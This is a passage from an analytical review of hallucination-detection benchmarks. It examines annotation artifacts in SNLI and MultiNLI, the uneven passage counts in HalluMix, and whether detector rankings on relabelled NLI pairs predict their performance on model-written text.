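In a sample balanced between faithful and hallucinated, about 90 percent of the hypotheses with "no" would still be hallucinated. "Only" also becomes a strong clue. It is not among the top words with three labels, but 86 percent of the hypotheses that contain it are neutral or contradiction. Few hypotheses contain these words, however, and even "no" occurs in only about one in twenty.

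The same paper gives a hypothesis-only score for two labels. The model was RoBERTa, trained on all of MultiNLI:

| | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | about 35% | about 65% |
| Hypothesis only | 62.0% | 72.6% |
| Premise and hypothesis | 90.4% | 94.0% |

The paper doesn't give the baselines in the first row. They follow from the nearly equal numbers of each label. A model that sees only the hypothesis gets about two fifths of the way from the baseline to a perfect score with three labels, and about a fifth of the way with two. The clues are also harder to learn after the labels are merged. A model trained on only 8,500 hypotheses was then 62.4 percent accurate, slightly worse than always answering "hallucinated".

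This small gain is partly a result of the 2-to-1 ratio of hallucinated to faithful pairs, which HalluMix removes by balancing its sample. Results from *Visual Entailment* (2019), which pairs SNLI's hypotheses with the original photographs, allow an estimate for balanced data. Its hypothesis-only model labelled 64.8 percent of entailments, 67.7 percent of neutral hypotheses and 67.6 percent of contradictions correctly. After merging, the model is also right when it mistakes a neutral hypothesis for a contradiction or the reverse. Suppose half of its mistakes on these two labels are of this kind. It then catches about 84 percent of the hallucinated items, and its accuracy on a balanced sample is

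(64.8 + 83.8) / 2 ≈ 74 percent.

If none of its mistakes are of this kind, the result is 66 percent. So a classifier that has learned SNLI's wording patterns could correctly label between two thirds and three quarters of a balanced set of items without a source text, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### The hard subset of SNLI

Gururangan and colleagues made snli-hard by running their hypothesis-only classifier on the SNLI test set and keeping the pairs it got wrong, about a third of the total.

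The selection of snli-hard used three labels, so it doesn't transfer perfectly to two. A contradiction that the classifier labelled neutral, or the reverse, counts as hard even though "hallucinated" would have been a correct guess. If the classifier's mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong labels, half the hallucinated pairs in snli-hard are of this kind. The classifier labelled every faithful pair in snli-hard neutral or contradiction. On a balanced sample, it would therefore get half of the hallucinated items right and none of the faithful ones, for an accuracy of 25 percent, which means the clues remain but mostly indicate the wrong label.

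Clues that involve both the premise and the hypothesis also remain. In the MultiNLI sample, entailed hypotheses contain on average 4.5 words that are not in the premise, compared with 5.8 for contradictions and 7.2 for neutral hypotheses. A program can count these words without understanding either sentence. Filtering with a hypothesis-only classifier largely does not remove this clue, because the classifier is not given the premise.

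Comparing scores on the two sets gives some idea of whether detectors use SNLI's clues. These are the accuracies that Emery and colleagues report:

| Detector | SNLI | snli-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Bespoke-Minicheck-7B | 0.880 | 0.921 |
| Azure Groundedness | 0.869 | 0.878 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.833 | 0.789 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 0.749 | 0.694 |
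| Patronus Lynx 8B | 0.699 | 0.686 |

Five of the seven detectors do worse on snli-hard, two do better, and the average falls from 0.825 to 0.805. With about 360 items from each source, differences of five points can easily arise by chance. A detector that used only the hypothesis would fall from about 74 to 25 percent by the estimates above, so these seven must get most of their accuracy from comparing the two texts.

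### Ten extra passages

HalluMix's conversion may add a stronger clue than any in the original pairs, because only the faithful items contain the ten unrelated passages. Emery and colleagues left them out of the hallucinated items because a random passage might support the hallucinated answer and make its label wrong.

That risk is real for vague hypotheses. The passages come from elsewhere in the benchmark, which contains many photo captions, and a caption about a man in a park would support "A man is outdoors" even if the original premise was about a man in a kitchen. But the choice also creates a difference between the two classes, whereas real search systems return irrelevant passages whether or not the eventual answer is faithful.

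With a one-sentence premise, a hallucinated item should have one passage and a faithful item should have eleven. A rule that labels an item "faithful" whenever it has more than ten passages would label all of these items correctly without using their text. If the rule labeled all the NLI items (a third of HalluMix) and half of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be 67 percent, six points below the weakest of the seven detectors.

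Source length gives away the label too. SNLI premises average 14 words, and Emery and colleagues report an average document length of 88 tokens for the NLI items. They do not explain whether "document" means the whole source text of an item or a single passage. Let *p* be the average length of a premise and *d* that of an added passage. Half the items have ten added passages, so the average source text has

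*p* + ½ × 10*d* = *p* + 5*d* tokens.

These estimates assume that *p* is 20, which allows for the longer premises in MultiNLI and RTE. If 88 is the average for whole source texts, *d* is about 14, and faithful items would average 156 tokens and hallucinated ones 20. If 88 is the average for single passages, then with an average of six passages per item, *p* + 5*d* is 6 × 88 = 528 and *d* is about 102. Faithful items would then average more than 1,000 tokens, and hallucinated ones still 20. On either reading, a simple length limit would separate most SNLI items by label.

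All of this is inferred from the described method, because the paper gives no passage counts or lengths for each label. The faithful example it prints does not quite fit that description. Its answer is that Hironobu Sakaguchi created *Final Fantasy*, and its source has seven passages, two about the games and five unrelated, including a news report about a pet pig and a caption about a boy with a wagon. The printed hallucinated example, about an American football game, has a single passage. If five is the usual number of added passages, a rule based on passage counts needs a lower threshold but works just as well on one-sentence premises.

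Nothing would have led the detectors that Emery and colleagues tested to use this rule, so their scores do not come from counting passages, but the imbalance can still affect them. Some detectors use the best match between an answer and any part of the source. Extra passages can raise that match but never lower it, so they make such a detector more likely to accept the answer, which is always correct for the examples with extra passages.

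The risk is greater for anyone who trains a detector on HalluMix or uses it to choose a threshold, since a model can learn to associate long sources with faithful answers. A sound fix would be to add the same number of passages to every item and check that none of them supports a hallucinated answer. Reporting the accuracy of a passage-counting rule next to the detectors' scores would also show how well the number of passages alone predicts the label.

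### Detectors trained on the same data

Many detectors start from a classifier trained on NLI data. The entailment classifier that Valjakka and colleagues tested was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, among other datasets, as was the best classifier in Badathala and colleagues' study. A benchmark made from these datasets gives such detectors an advantage over detectors trained on other data.

The most direct form of exposure is training on the test item itself. Emery and colleagues do not say which splits they sampled. MultiNLI has public labels only for its training and development sets, and 95 percent of those pairs are in the training set. For SNLI, the training set is 96 percent of the whole. A random sample would therefore consist almost entirely of pairs that these classifiers trained on. Since snli-hard comes from the test set, memorisation should also make detectors do better on SNLI than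 on snli-hard. The average gap is small, which suggests that memorisation contributes little, provided that the SNLI items come mainly from the training set.

A detector can also benefit from learning the annotators' standard for entailment, even if it has seen none of the test items. Bowman and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, found that training the language model XLNet on MultiNLI before RTE raised its accuracy on RTE from 69.0 to 87.7 percent. Much of this gain may be real skill at inference, which would help with any source text. But the gain didn't extend to pronouns, as XLNet scored 63.5 percent on a set of Winograd sentences both with and without the MultiNLI training. On HalluMix, Azure and Vertex similarly score well on RTE and near chance on WNLI, though that is only weak evidence about their training.

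Emery and colleagues suspect that detectors saw well-known datasets such as SNLI and SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, in training because the results on them were unusually good. They do not list what each detector trained on, and the scores alone can't confirm exposure. Patronus Lynx, a Llama model fine-tuned on hallucination datasets, has an accuracy of 0.890 on SQuAD but only 0.699 on SNLI. Its training could explain the gap, but so could its input format. Lynx expects a question with every answer, and NLI items have none, so Emery and colleagues had to enter "None" in that field.

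Training on data with superficial clues does harm mainly when the clues change. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Judging by the Cover* with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. The true answers more often contain words like "no" and "nothing". They trained classifiers on these answers and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the usual features of a true one. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7 percent of the time. After training on a version of TruthfulQA without the pairs whose clues most revealed the true answer, it was right 45.0 percent of the time. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2 percent, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

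On another 131 pairs with natural wording, the two versions scored 63.4 and 61.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By analogy, a detector that learned from SNLI to treat negation as a sign of hallucination might seem to work well on most text but wrongly flag an accurate summary of a leaflet that says a drug is not safe in pregnancy. These studies did not test that case.

### Artifacts in other hallucination benchmarks

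These problems can be much worse in benchmarks whose hallucinations were written by language models. Namjoo and colleagues used the same simple test on TruthfulQA and 13 other datasets. Their classifier uses only six features of an answer, which measure negation, hedging, length and variety of words. They report AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random answer from one class above a random answer from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

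| Dataset | AUC from six features of the answer |
|---|---|
| HaluEval (question answering) | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |

HaluEval pairs correct answers to questions with hallucinated ones written by ChatGPT. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so the label can almost be predicted from length alone. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated responses also tend to be longer in other datasets. Length may therefore be useful evidence in practice, but a detector that relies on it is not checking the source. In MultiNLI the differences in length are small, with averages of 11.4 words for entailment, 12.5 for neutral and 11.0 for contradiction.

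By this measure, NLI pairs are a better basis for a benchmark than HaluEval. But the six features leave out words such as "animal" and "outdoors", so they miss some of SNLI's best-known clues. The main text of *Judging by the Cover* doesn't explain how the test handles neutral pairs, so its SNLI and MultiNLI figures may not apply to the two-way mapping.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for artifacts in a different group of 22 detectors, which mostly use a language model's internal states or output probabilities. In four of its six benchmarks, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the model is given the answer text as input instead of writing the answer itself. A baseline that compares only the wording of correct and hallucinated answers had an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. The paper's formula gives one similarity score per pair of answers, so it is unclear how the baseline ranks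 individual answers, but Namjoo and colleagues' 0.973 also supports the conclusion that wording alone can give away the label.

An experiment with the researchers' own detector, DRIFT, is stronger evidence. Its AUC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. On RAGTruth, a set of model-written responses that human experts annotated, its AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing, and most of the other methods were also close to 0.5.

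Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a second benchmark, HaluBench, as free of such problems and describe its answers as freely generated. They report an AUC of 0.91 for DRIFT on it. But according to Namjoo and colleagues, 10,000 of its 14,900 test items come directly from HaluEval, and their six features alone give an AUC of 0.971 on those items. In *PARALLAX*'s own results table, the wording baseline scores 0.77 on HaluBench, well above chance. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a classifier that uses only the words of the answer reaches 0.842 on the full benchmark. That paper therefore also uses a version filtered by answer length. On this version, detectors with access to a model's internal states still beat the word-based classifier by more than 0.1.

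These checks all use only the answers, so none of them would reveal a difference in the number of source passages. A benchmark like HalluMix needs a separate test of whether the label can be predicted from the source text alone.

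## Relabelled pairs and the errors language models make

Premise 4 of the argument for the two-way mapping is that unsupported hypotheses in NLI pairs resemble language model hallucinations. If they do, detectors that do well on relabelled pairs should also do well on machine-written text.

This prediction has a stronger and a weaker version. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together, and write *S*(*d*; *B*) for the score of detector *d* on benchmark *B*. The stronger version is that *S*(*d*; NLI pairs) is close to *S*(*d*; model output) for every detector. The weaker version is that both sets of scores rank the detectors in the same order, which is enough to choose the best one.

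### Early tests on summaries, 2019 to 2022

The first evidence came from researchers who used models trained on NLI data to find errors in news summaries. This work is dated because the models were far weaker than current ones, but it compares the models' performance on NLI with their performance on machine-written text more directly than most later studies do.

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had a summarization model produce several candidate summaries of each article and used an NLI model to pick the best. They scored each summary essentially as HaluMap's support score does, by finding the best support anywhere in the article for each summary sentence and averaging the results.

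Online workers had labelled five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles. For 107 articles, these included both correct and incorrect ones, and the summarization model's first choice was incorrect for 42.1 percent of those articles. In a second test, the NLI models had to pick the correct one of two summary sentences, given the source sentence.

| NLI model | Trained on | NLI accuracy | Incorrect summary ranked first | Incorrect sentence preferred |
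|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | SNLI | 86.4% | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.5% | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 70.3% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| SSE | MultiNLI | 73.7% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 83.6% | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Random choice | | | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Humans | | | | 16.1% |

DA labelled 86.4 percent of SNLI pairs correctly but chose summaries no better than chance. When Falke and colleagues used ESIM to choose summaries of 100 new articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. They concluded that NLI performance does not transfer directly to summaries.

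That is clearly right about the level of accuracy, but the ranking of the models carries over better. Among models trained on the same dataset, those with higher NLI accuracy always made fewer mistakes in the sentence test. In the summary test, only InferSent and SSE changed places.

One error shows why high NLI accuracy was not enough. The source sentence is about a home that "was built for" a former Australian prime minister and has been opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary says the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this an entailment probability of at least 96 percent. Nearly every word in the summary comes from the source, and in MultiNLI the hypotheses with the fewest new words tend to be entailments. This clue helps on NLI pairs but is misleading here, because a summarization model that scrambles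 its source makes errors with few new words.

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) blamed earlier failures largely on input length, because NLI models are trained on pairs of sentences and researchers had been giving them whole documents. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although the document did not support the last sentence. When the model compared single sentences instead, the highest entailment scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04.

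They tested this on six collections of annotated summaries. A model trained on MultiNLI averaged 56.4 percent balanced accuracy when it read the whole document and summary at once, and 71.2 percent when it compared each summary sentence with two document sentences at a time and combined the scores by Falke and colleagues' formula. A small trained layer that combined the scores more flexibly raised this to 73.5 percent. The best version, which was also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, reached 74.4 percent.

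Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Falke and colleagues had already compared single sentences, so their poor results must have another cause, probably weaker models and training data. The model trained on both MultiNLI and VitaminC also scored 72.1 percent whether it was given whole documents or single sentences. Training data mattered too. With the simple formula, a large model trained on SNLI scored 66.6 percent, and one trained on MultiNLI scored 70.9 percent. Laban and colleagues attribute the gap to SNLI's photo captions, which are unlike news.

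By 2022 a large NLI model was one of the best detectors available. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 methods on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims to be checked. An NLI model with 11 billion parameters, trained on ANLI, had an average AUC of 0.815, almost the same as SummaC's simple formula (0.814) and a method that generates and answers questions about the text (0.807). The next best method scored 0.722. Size helped, since a smaller version of the same model scored 0.768.

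The *TRUE* results also allow a rough test of premise 4. Two of the datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, consist mostly of claims that people wrote and labelled as supported, refuted or undecided by a passage. Honovich and colleagues counted the supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent, which is the two-way mapping. Five other datasets consist almost entirely of machine-written summaries. One can rank the methods on each kind of data and compare the two rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For the eight methods in the main results that were not trained on VitaminC, the coefficient is 0.69. Adding two sets of machine-written dialogue to the summaries raises it to 0.83.

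This supports the weaker version of premise 4, but the eight methods range from counting shared words to an 11-billion-parameter model, and any reasonable test would separate those. The top two methods and the bottom one are the same in both rankings. In between, QuestEval falls from third on the claims to seventh on the summaries, and FactCC rises from seventh to fourth. The stronger version has less support, because the large NLI model averaged 0.91 on the claims and 0.83 on the summaries.

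### The reversed ranking in HalluMix

HalluMix contains both relabelled NLI pairs and summaries, and the detectors that do best on one tend to do worst on the other. Bespoke-Minicheck-7B is 85 to 97 percent accurate on the six NLI sources but 51 to 59 percent on three sources with long documents: arXiv papers, PubMed papers and US government reports. Patronus Lynx 8B scores 66 to 76 percent on the NLI sources and 91 to 94 percent on the long documents.

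Emery and colleagues mention this pattern but do not measure it. These averages follow from the accuracies they report for each source:

| Detector | NLI (6 sources) | All summaries (7 sources) | Long documents (3) | Other summaries (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Minicheck-7B | 0.904 | 0.695 | 0.561 | 0.796 |
| Quotient Detections | 0.873 | 0.724 | 0.613 | 0.807 |
| Azure Groundedness | 0.836 | 0.736 | 0.561 | 0.867 |
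| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.700 | 0.774 |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.911 | 0.761 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 0.704 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 0.773 |

Spearman's coefficient for *n* detectors is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *D* is the difference between a detector's two ranks. For the NLI sources and all summaries, the squared differences add up to 110, so ρ = 1 − 660/336 = −0.96. The ranking is almost exactly reversed.

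The long documents cause the reversal. With those three sources alone the coefficient is −0.93, but with the other four it is +0.75. So on shorter summaries, the detectors that are good at NLI pairs also tend to be good at summaries. But with only seven detectors, a coefficient needs to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Some detectors do badly on long summaries because of how they combine verdicts. Bespoke-Minicheck and Quotient Detections check an answer one sentence at a time and flag the whole answer if any sentence fails. If a detector wrongly flags each supported sentence with independent probability *f*, it accepts a faithful answer of *n* sentences with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 10 percent, it accepts 90 percent of faithful one-sentence answers, 48 percent of those with seven sentences, and 12 percent of those with twenty. Even if it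 caught every hallucinated answer, its accuracy on a balanced set would fall from 95 to 74 to 56 percent. NLI answers are nearly always one sentence, so testing on them can't expose this problem.

The high scores on long documents are also less impressive because the hallucinated summaries in these sources are accurate summaries of other documents. A detector can reject a summary of a physics paper because the source text is about farm subsidies, without checking any of the summary's claims. Lynx's 93 percent is therefore weak evidence that it would notice one wrong figure in an otherwise accurate summary. Azure's average has the further problem that Emery and colleagues could not get results from Azure for 304 of the longest examples.

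More importantly, people wrote the summaries in these sources, so the comparison contains no errors made by a language model. It does show that results on short pairs do not carry over to long texts.

The coefficient between the NLI sources and the five question-answering sources is 0.07 across all seven detectors, but 0.71 without Lynx, which ranks last on NLI and first on question answering. Lynx's low NLI scores may partly reflect its input format, which expects a question that NLI items lack.

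### Natural and injected errors

Belikova and Rykov distinguish three ways that hallucinations get into a benchmark. Natural hallucinations occur when a model does an ordinary task. Semi-natural ones are also a model's own mistakes, but researchers make them more likely, for example by withholding the text needed to answer a question. Synthetic ones are errors that someone inserted or asked a model to write. Belikova and Rykov warn that success at detecting synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) makes the same argument for a benchmark built entirely from real conversations. Relabelled NLI pairs are closest to the synthetic kind, except that people, not models, were asked to write the unsupported sentences.

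*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* puts numbers on the difference. It lists seven properties that a good benchmark should have:

- natural hallucinations;
- test labels that people have checked;
- long source texts;
- training labels with realistic mistakes;
- both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations;
- answers from several language models;
- several subject areas.

None of the 23 existing benchmarks the paper examines has all seven properties. Pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI would provide checked test labels, both types of hallucination and a range of subjects (from MultiNLI). Their mostly unchecked training labels might count as realistically noisy. But the pairs include no natural hallucinations, long source texts or answers from language models.

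The paper tests several detectors on HaluEval, whose hallucinations ChatGPT wrote on request, and on benchmarks with naturally occurring ones, including its own, TRIVIA+. The table shows two of the detectors. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, was fine-tuned separately on each benchmark's training data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prompted without examples. The first score column gives the F1 of always answering "hallucinated", calculated from the share of hallucinated test items that the paper's other figures imply.

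| Benchmark | Hallucinations | Always "hallucinated", F1 | Fine-tuned, F1 | Fine-tuned, AUC | Claude, F1 | Claude, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.67 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.31 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.617 | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.52 | 0.663 | 0.777 | 0.694 | 0.766 |

The fine-tuned detector is nearly perfect on HaluEval and much worse on natural errors. The paper concludes that errors written on request are easier to detect than natural ones, even though the two may look similar to a human reader.

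For Claude, the F1 scores make the evidence look stronger than it is. Half of the HaluEval items are hallucinated, but only about 18 percent of the RAGTruth test items are, and F1 tends to be lower when hallucinations are rare. AUC does not depend on that share, and Claude's AUC was about the same on RAGTruth as on HaluEval. It was lower on TRIVIA+, but the source texts there are much longer. Artificial errors therefore most clearly help detectors that can train on them and learn cues in their wording, such as HaluEval's telltale answer lengths.

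Source length again affects scores. On TRIVIA+, Claude's F1 was 0.71 for source texts under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Some of this drop could be due to a different share of hallucinated items in each group, which the paper does not report. A typical SNLI premise has fewer than 100 characters, so SNLI scores don't measure performance on long texts, where detectors do worst.

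### Benign and questionable hallucinations

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, used finer labels than "faithful" and "hallucinated" for 750 summaries that ten language models wrote of 75 short passages. Annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, could mark a part of a summary as:

- *unwanted*, if it clearly contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true;
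- *benign*, if it is clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader would accept or welcome it;
- *questionable*, if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

Each summary then received the worst label given to any of its parts. In this scheme, Mr Juncker's title would be benign and an invented job title would be unwanted. Both would be neutral in NLI terms and hallucinated after relabelling.

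Whether benign and questionable hallucinations count alongside unwanted ones can change which language model looks more reliable. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third out of ten models, with 48 percent of its summaries affected. When all three kinds counted, 82.7 percent were affected and it came seventh. Detectors trained or selected on a benchmark with the two-way mapping would count all three kinds, whether or not users want that.

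The extra labels are harder to apply consistently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 when annotators separated consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but 0.68 with benign as a third class. It was 0.58 when benign summaries counted as consistent and questionable ones formed the third class. Before annotators discussed their disagreements, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. In a benchmark with two labels, someone still has to decide which label questionable cases get, although the final labels don't show that difficulty.

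Bao and colleagues scored detectors by counting unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and the rest as acceptable. The best detector, Ragas with GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3 percent. True-NLI, an entailment model from the *TRUE* project, scored 51.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Bao and colleagues deliberately selected passages whose summaries had divided several popular detectors, including True-NLI. These scores are therefore weaker evidence against premise 4 than they look, even though NLI-based detectors do well on NLI pairs. If two detectors disagree about every item in a test, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies add up to 100 percent, however good both are on ordinary summaries. The best-scoring detectors on FaithBench were not among those used for the selection. The scores show that some model errors are very hard to detect,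 but they do not estimate accuracy on ordinary summaries.

### Recent results on model output

Better prompts have improved results on FaithBench. *FaithBench* reports a balanced accuracy of 56.2 percent for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 79.5 percent for GPT-4o with FaithJudge, which gives the model human-annotated hallucinations as examples. The reasoning model o3-mini reached 84.0 percent at its high setting.

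*FaithLens* makes a broader comparison across 12 tasks, including summaries, answers to questions and retrieval-augmented generation. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, GPT-4.1 averaged 83.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning averaged 84.4. *FaithLens* also introduces a detector with only 8 billion parameters, which did better on average than o3 and GPT-5.2. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

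Scores varied greatly between tasks. On long answers to questions, o3 scored 87.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.4, but on one set of news summaries o3 scored 67.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.8. So even a human-labelled set of model output can be a poor guide to which detector will do better on another set. Failing to predict every ranking is therefore not a good reason to reject NLI pairs. A sensible standard is whether they predict results on model output as well as a different set of model output would, but none of these studies measures that.

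Researchers still use NLI data to build detectors. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tests small models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI as low-compute detectors, while noting the early finding that standard NLI datasets transferred poorly to summaries. A detector can learn something useful from training on a million short NLI pairs even if its test score on a few hundred more poorly predicts its performance in practice.

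### The case for short pairs

The best argument for short pairs is that they isolate one inference at a time, which helps show what someone improving a detector needs to fix. If a detector wrongly accepts "The table broke" when the pronoun could refer only to a butterfly wing or a table, the mistake almost certainly concerns the pronoun. If it accepts a wrong sentence in a summary of a 50-page report, it may have missed the relevant passage, misread it, or combined several correct verdicts badly.

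People can also label short pairs more consistently. Fleiss's kappa is 0.70 for SNLI, compared with 0.46 for the TRIVIA+ answers that had three independent votes. The comparison is loose because the labels and annotators differ, but it is consistent with long texts being harder to check. Label errors matter most on hard items. When Honovich and colleagues examined 80 items that their three best methods all got wrong, 35 seemed to have the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

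Neither advantage requires NLI data. One can make short pairs from a language model's own output by matching each sentence of an answer with the part of the source that bears on it. Falke and colleagues did this with their 373 pairs of correct and incorrect summary sentences. Such pairs also make it possible to locate a detector's problem:

1. Test the detector on an answer sentence with the whole source text.
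2. If it is wrong, test it again with only the relevant source sentence.
3. If it is now right, it probably had trouble finding the evidence or ignoring the rest of the text. If it is still wrong, the inference itself is the problem.

This works for claims that depend on one or two source sentences, but not for claims that combine facts from all over a document or for additions that have no relevant sentence to compare them with. Checking that a long text never mentions something is a different task from checking that a caption doesn't.

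Relabelled NLI pairs are still plausible as a minimum requirement, since a detector that can't judge one sentence against another is unlikely to manage a whole report, but HalluMix can't confirm this. Lynx seems to be a counterexample, with the lowest average on HalluMix's NLI pairs and the highest on its long documents. However, those long documents only require a detector to notice a change of subject, and the missing question may have lowered Lynx's score on the NLI pairs.

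A direct test of premise 4 would compare how the same detectors rank on relabelled pairs and on human-labelled model output, with source texts and answers of similar length. It would need many more than seven detectors, because with so few, a true correlation of, for example, 0.5 would usually be indistinguishable from chance. It should also report additions and denials separately, since a detector could rank well on both kinds of text for different reasons.
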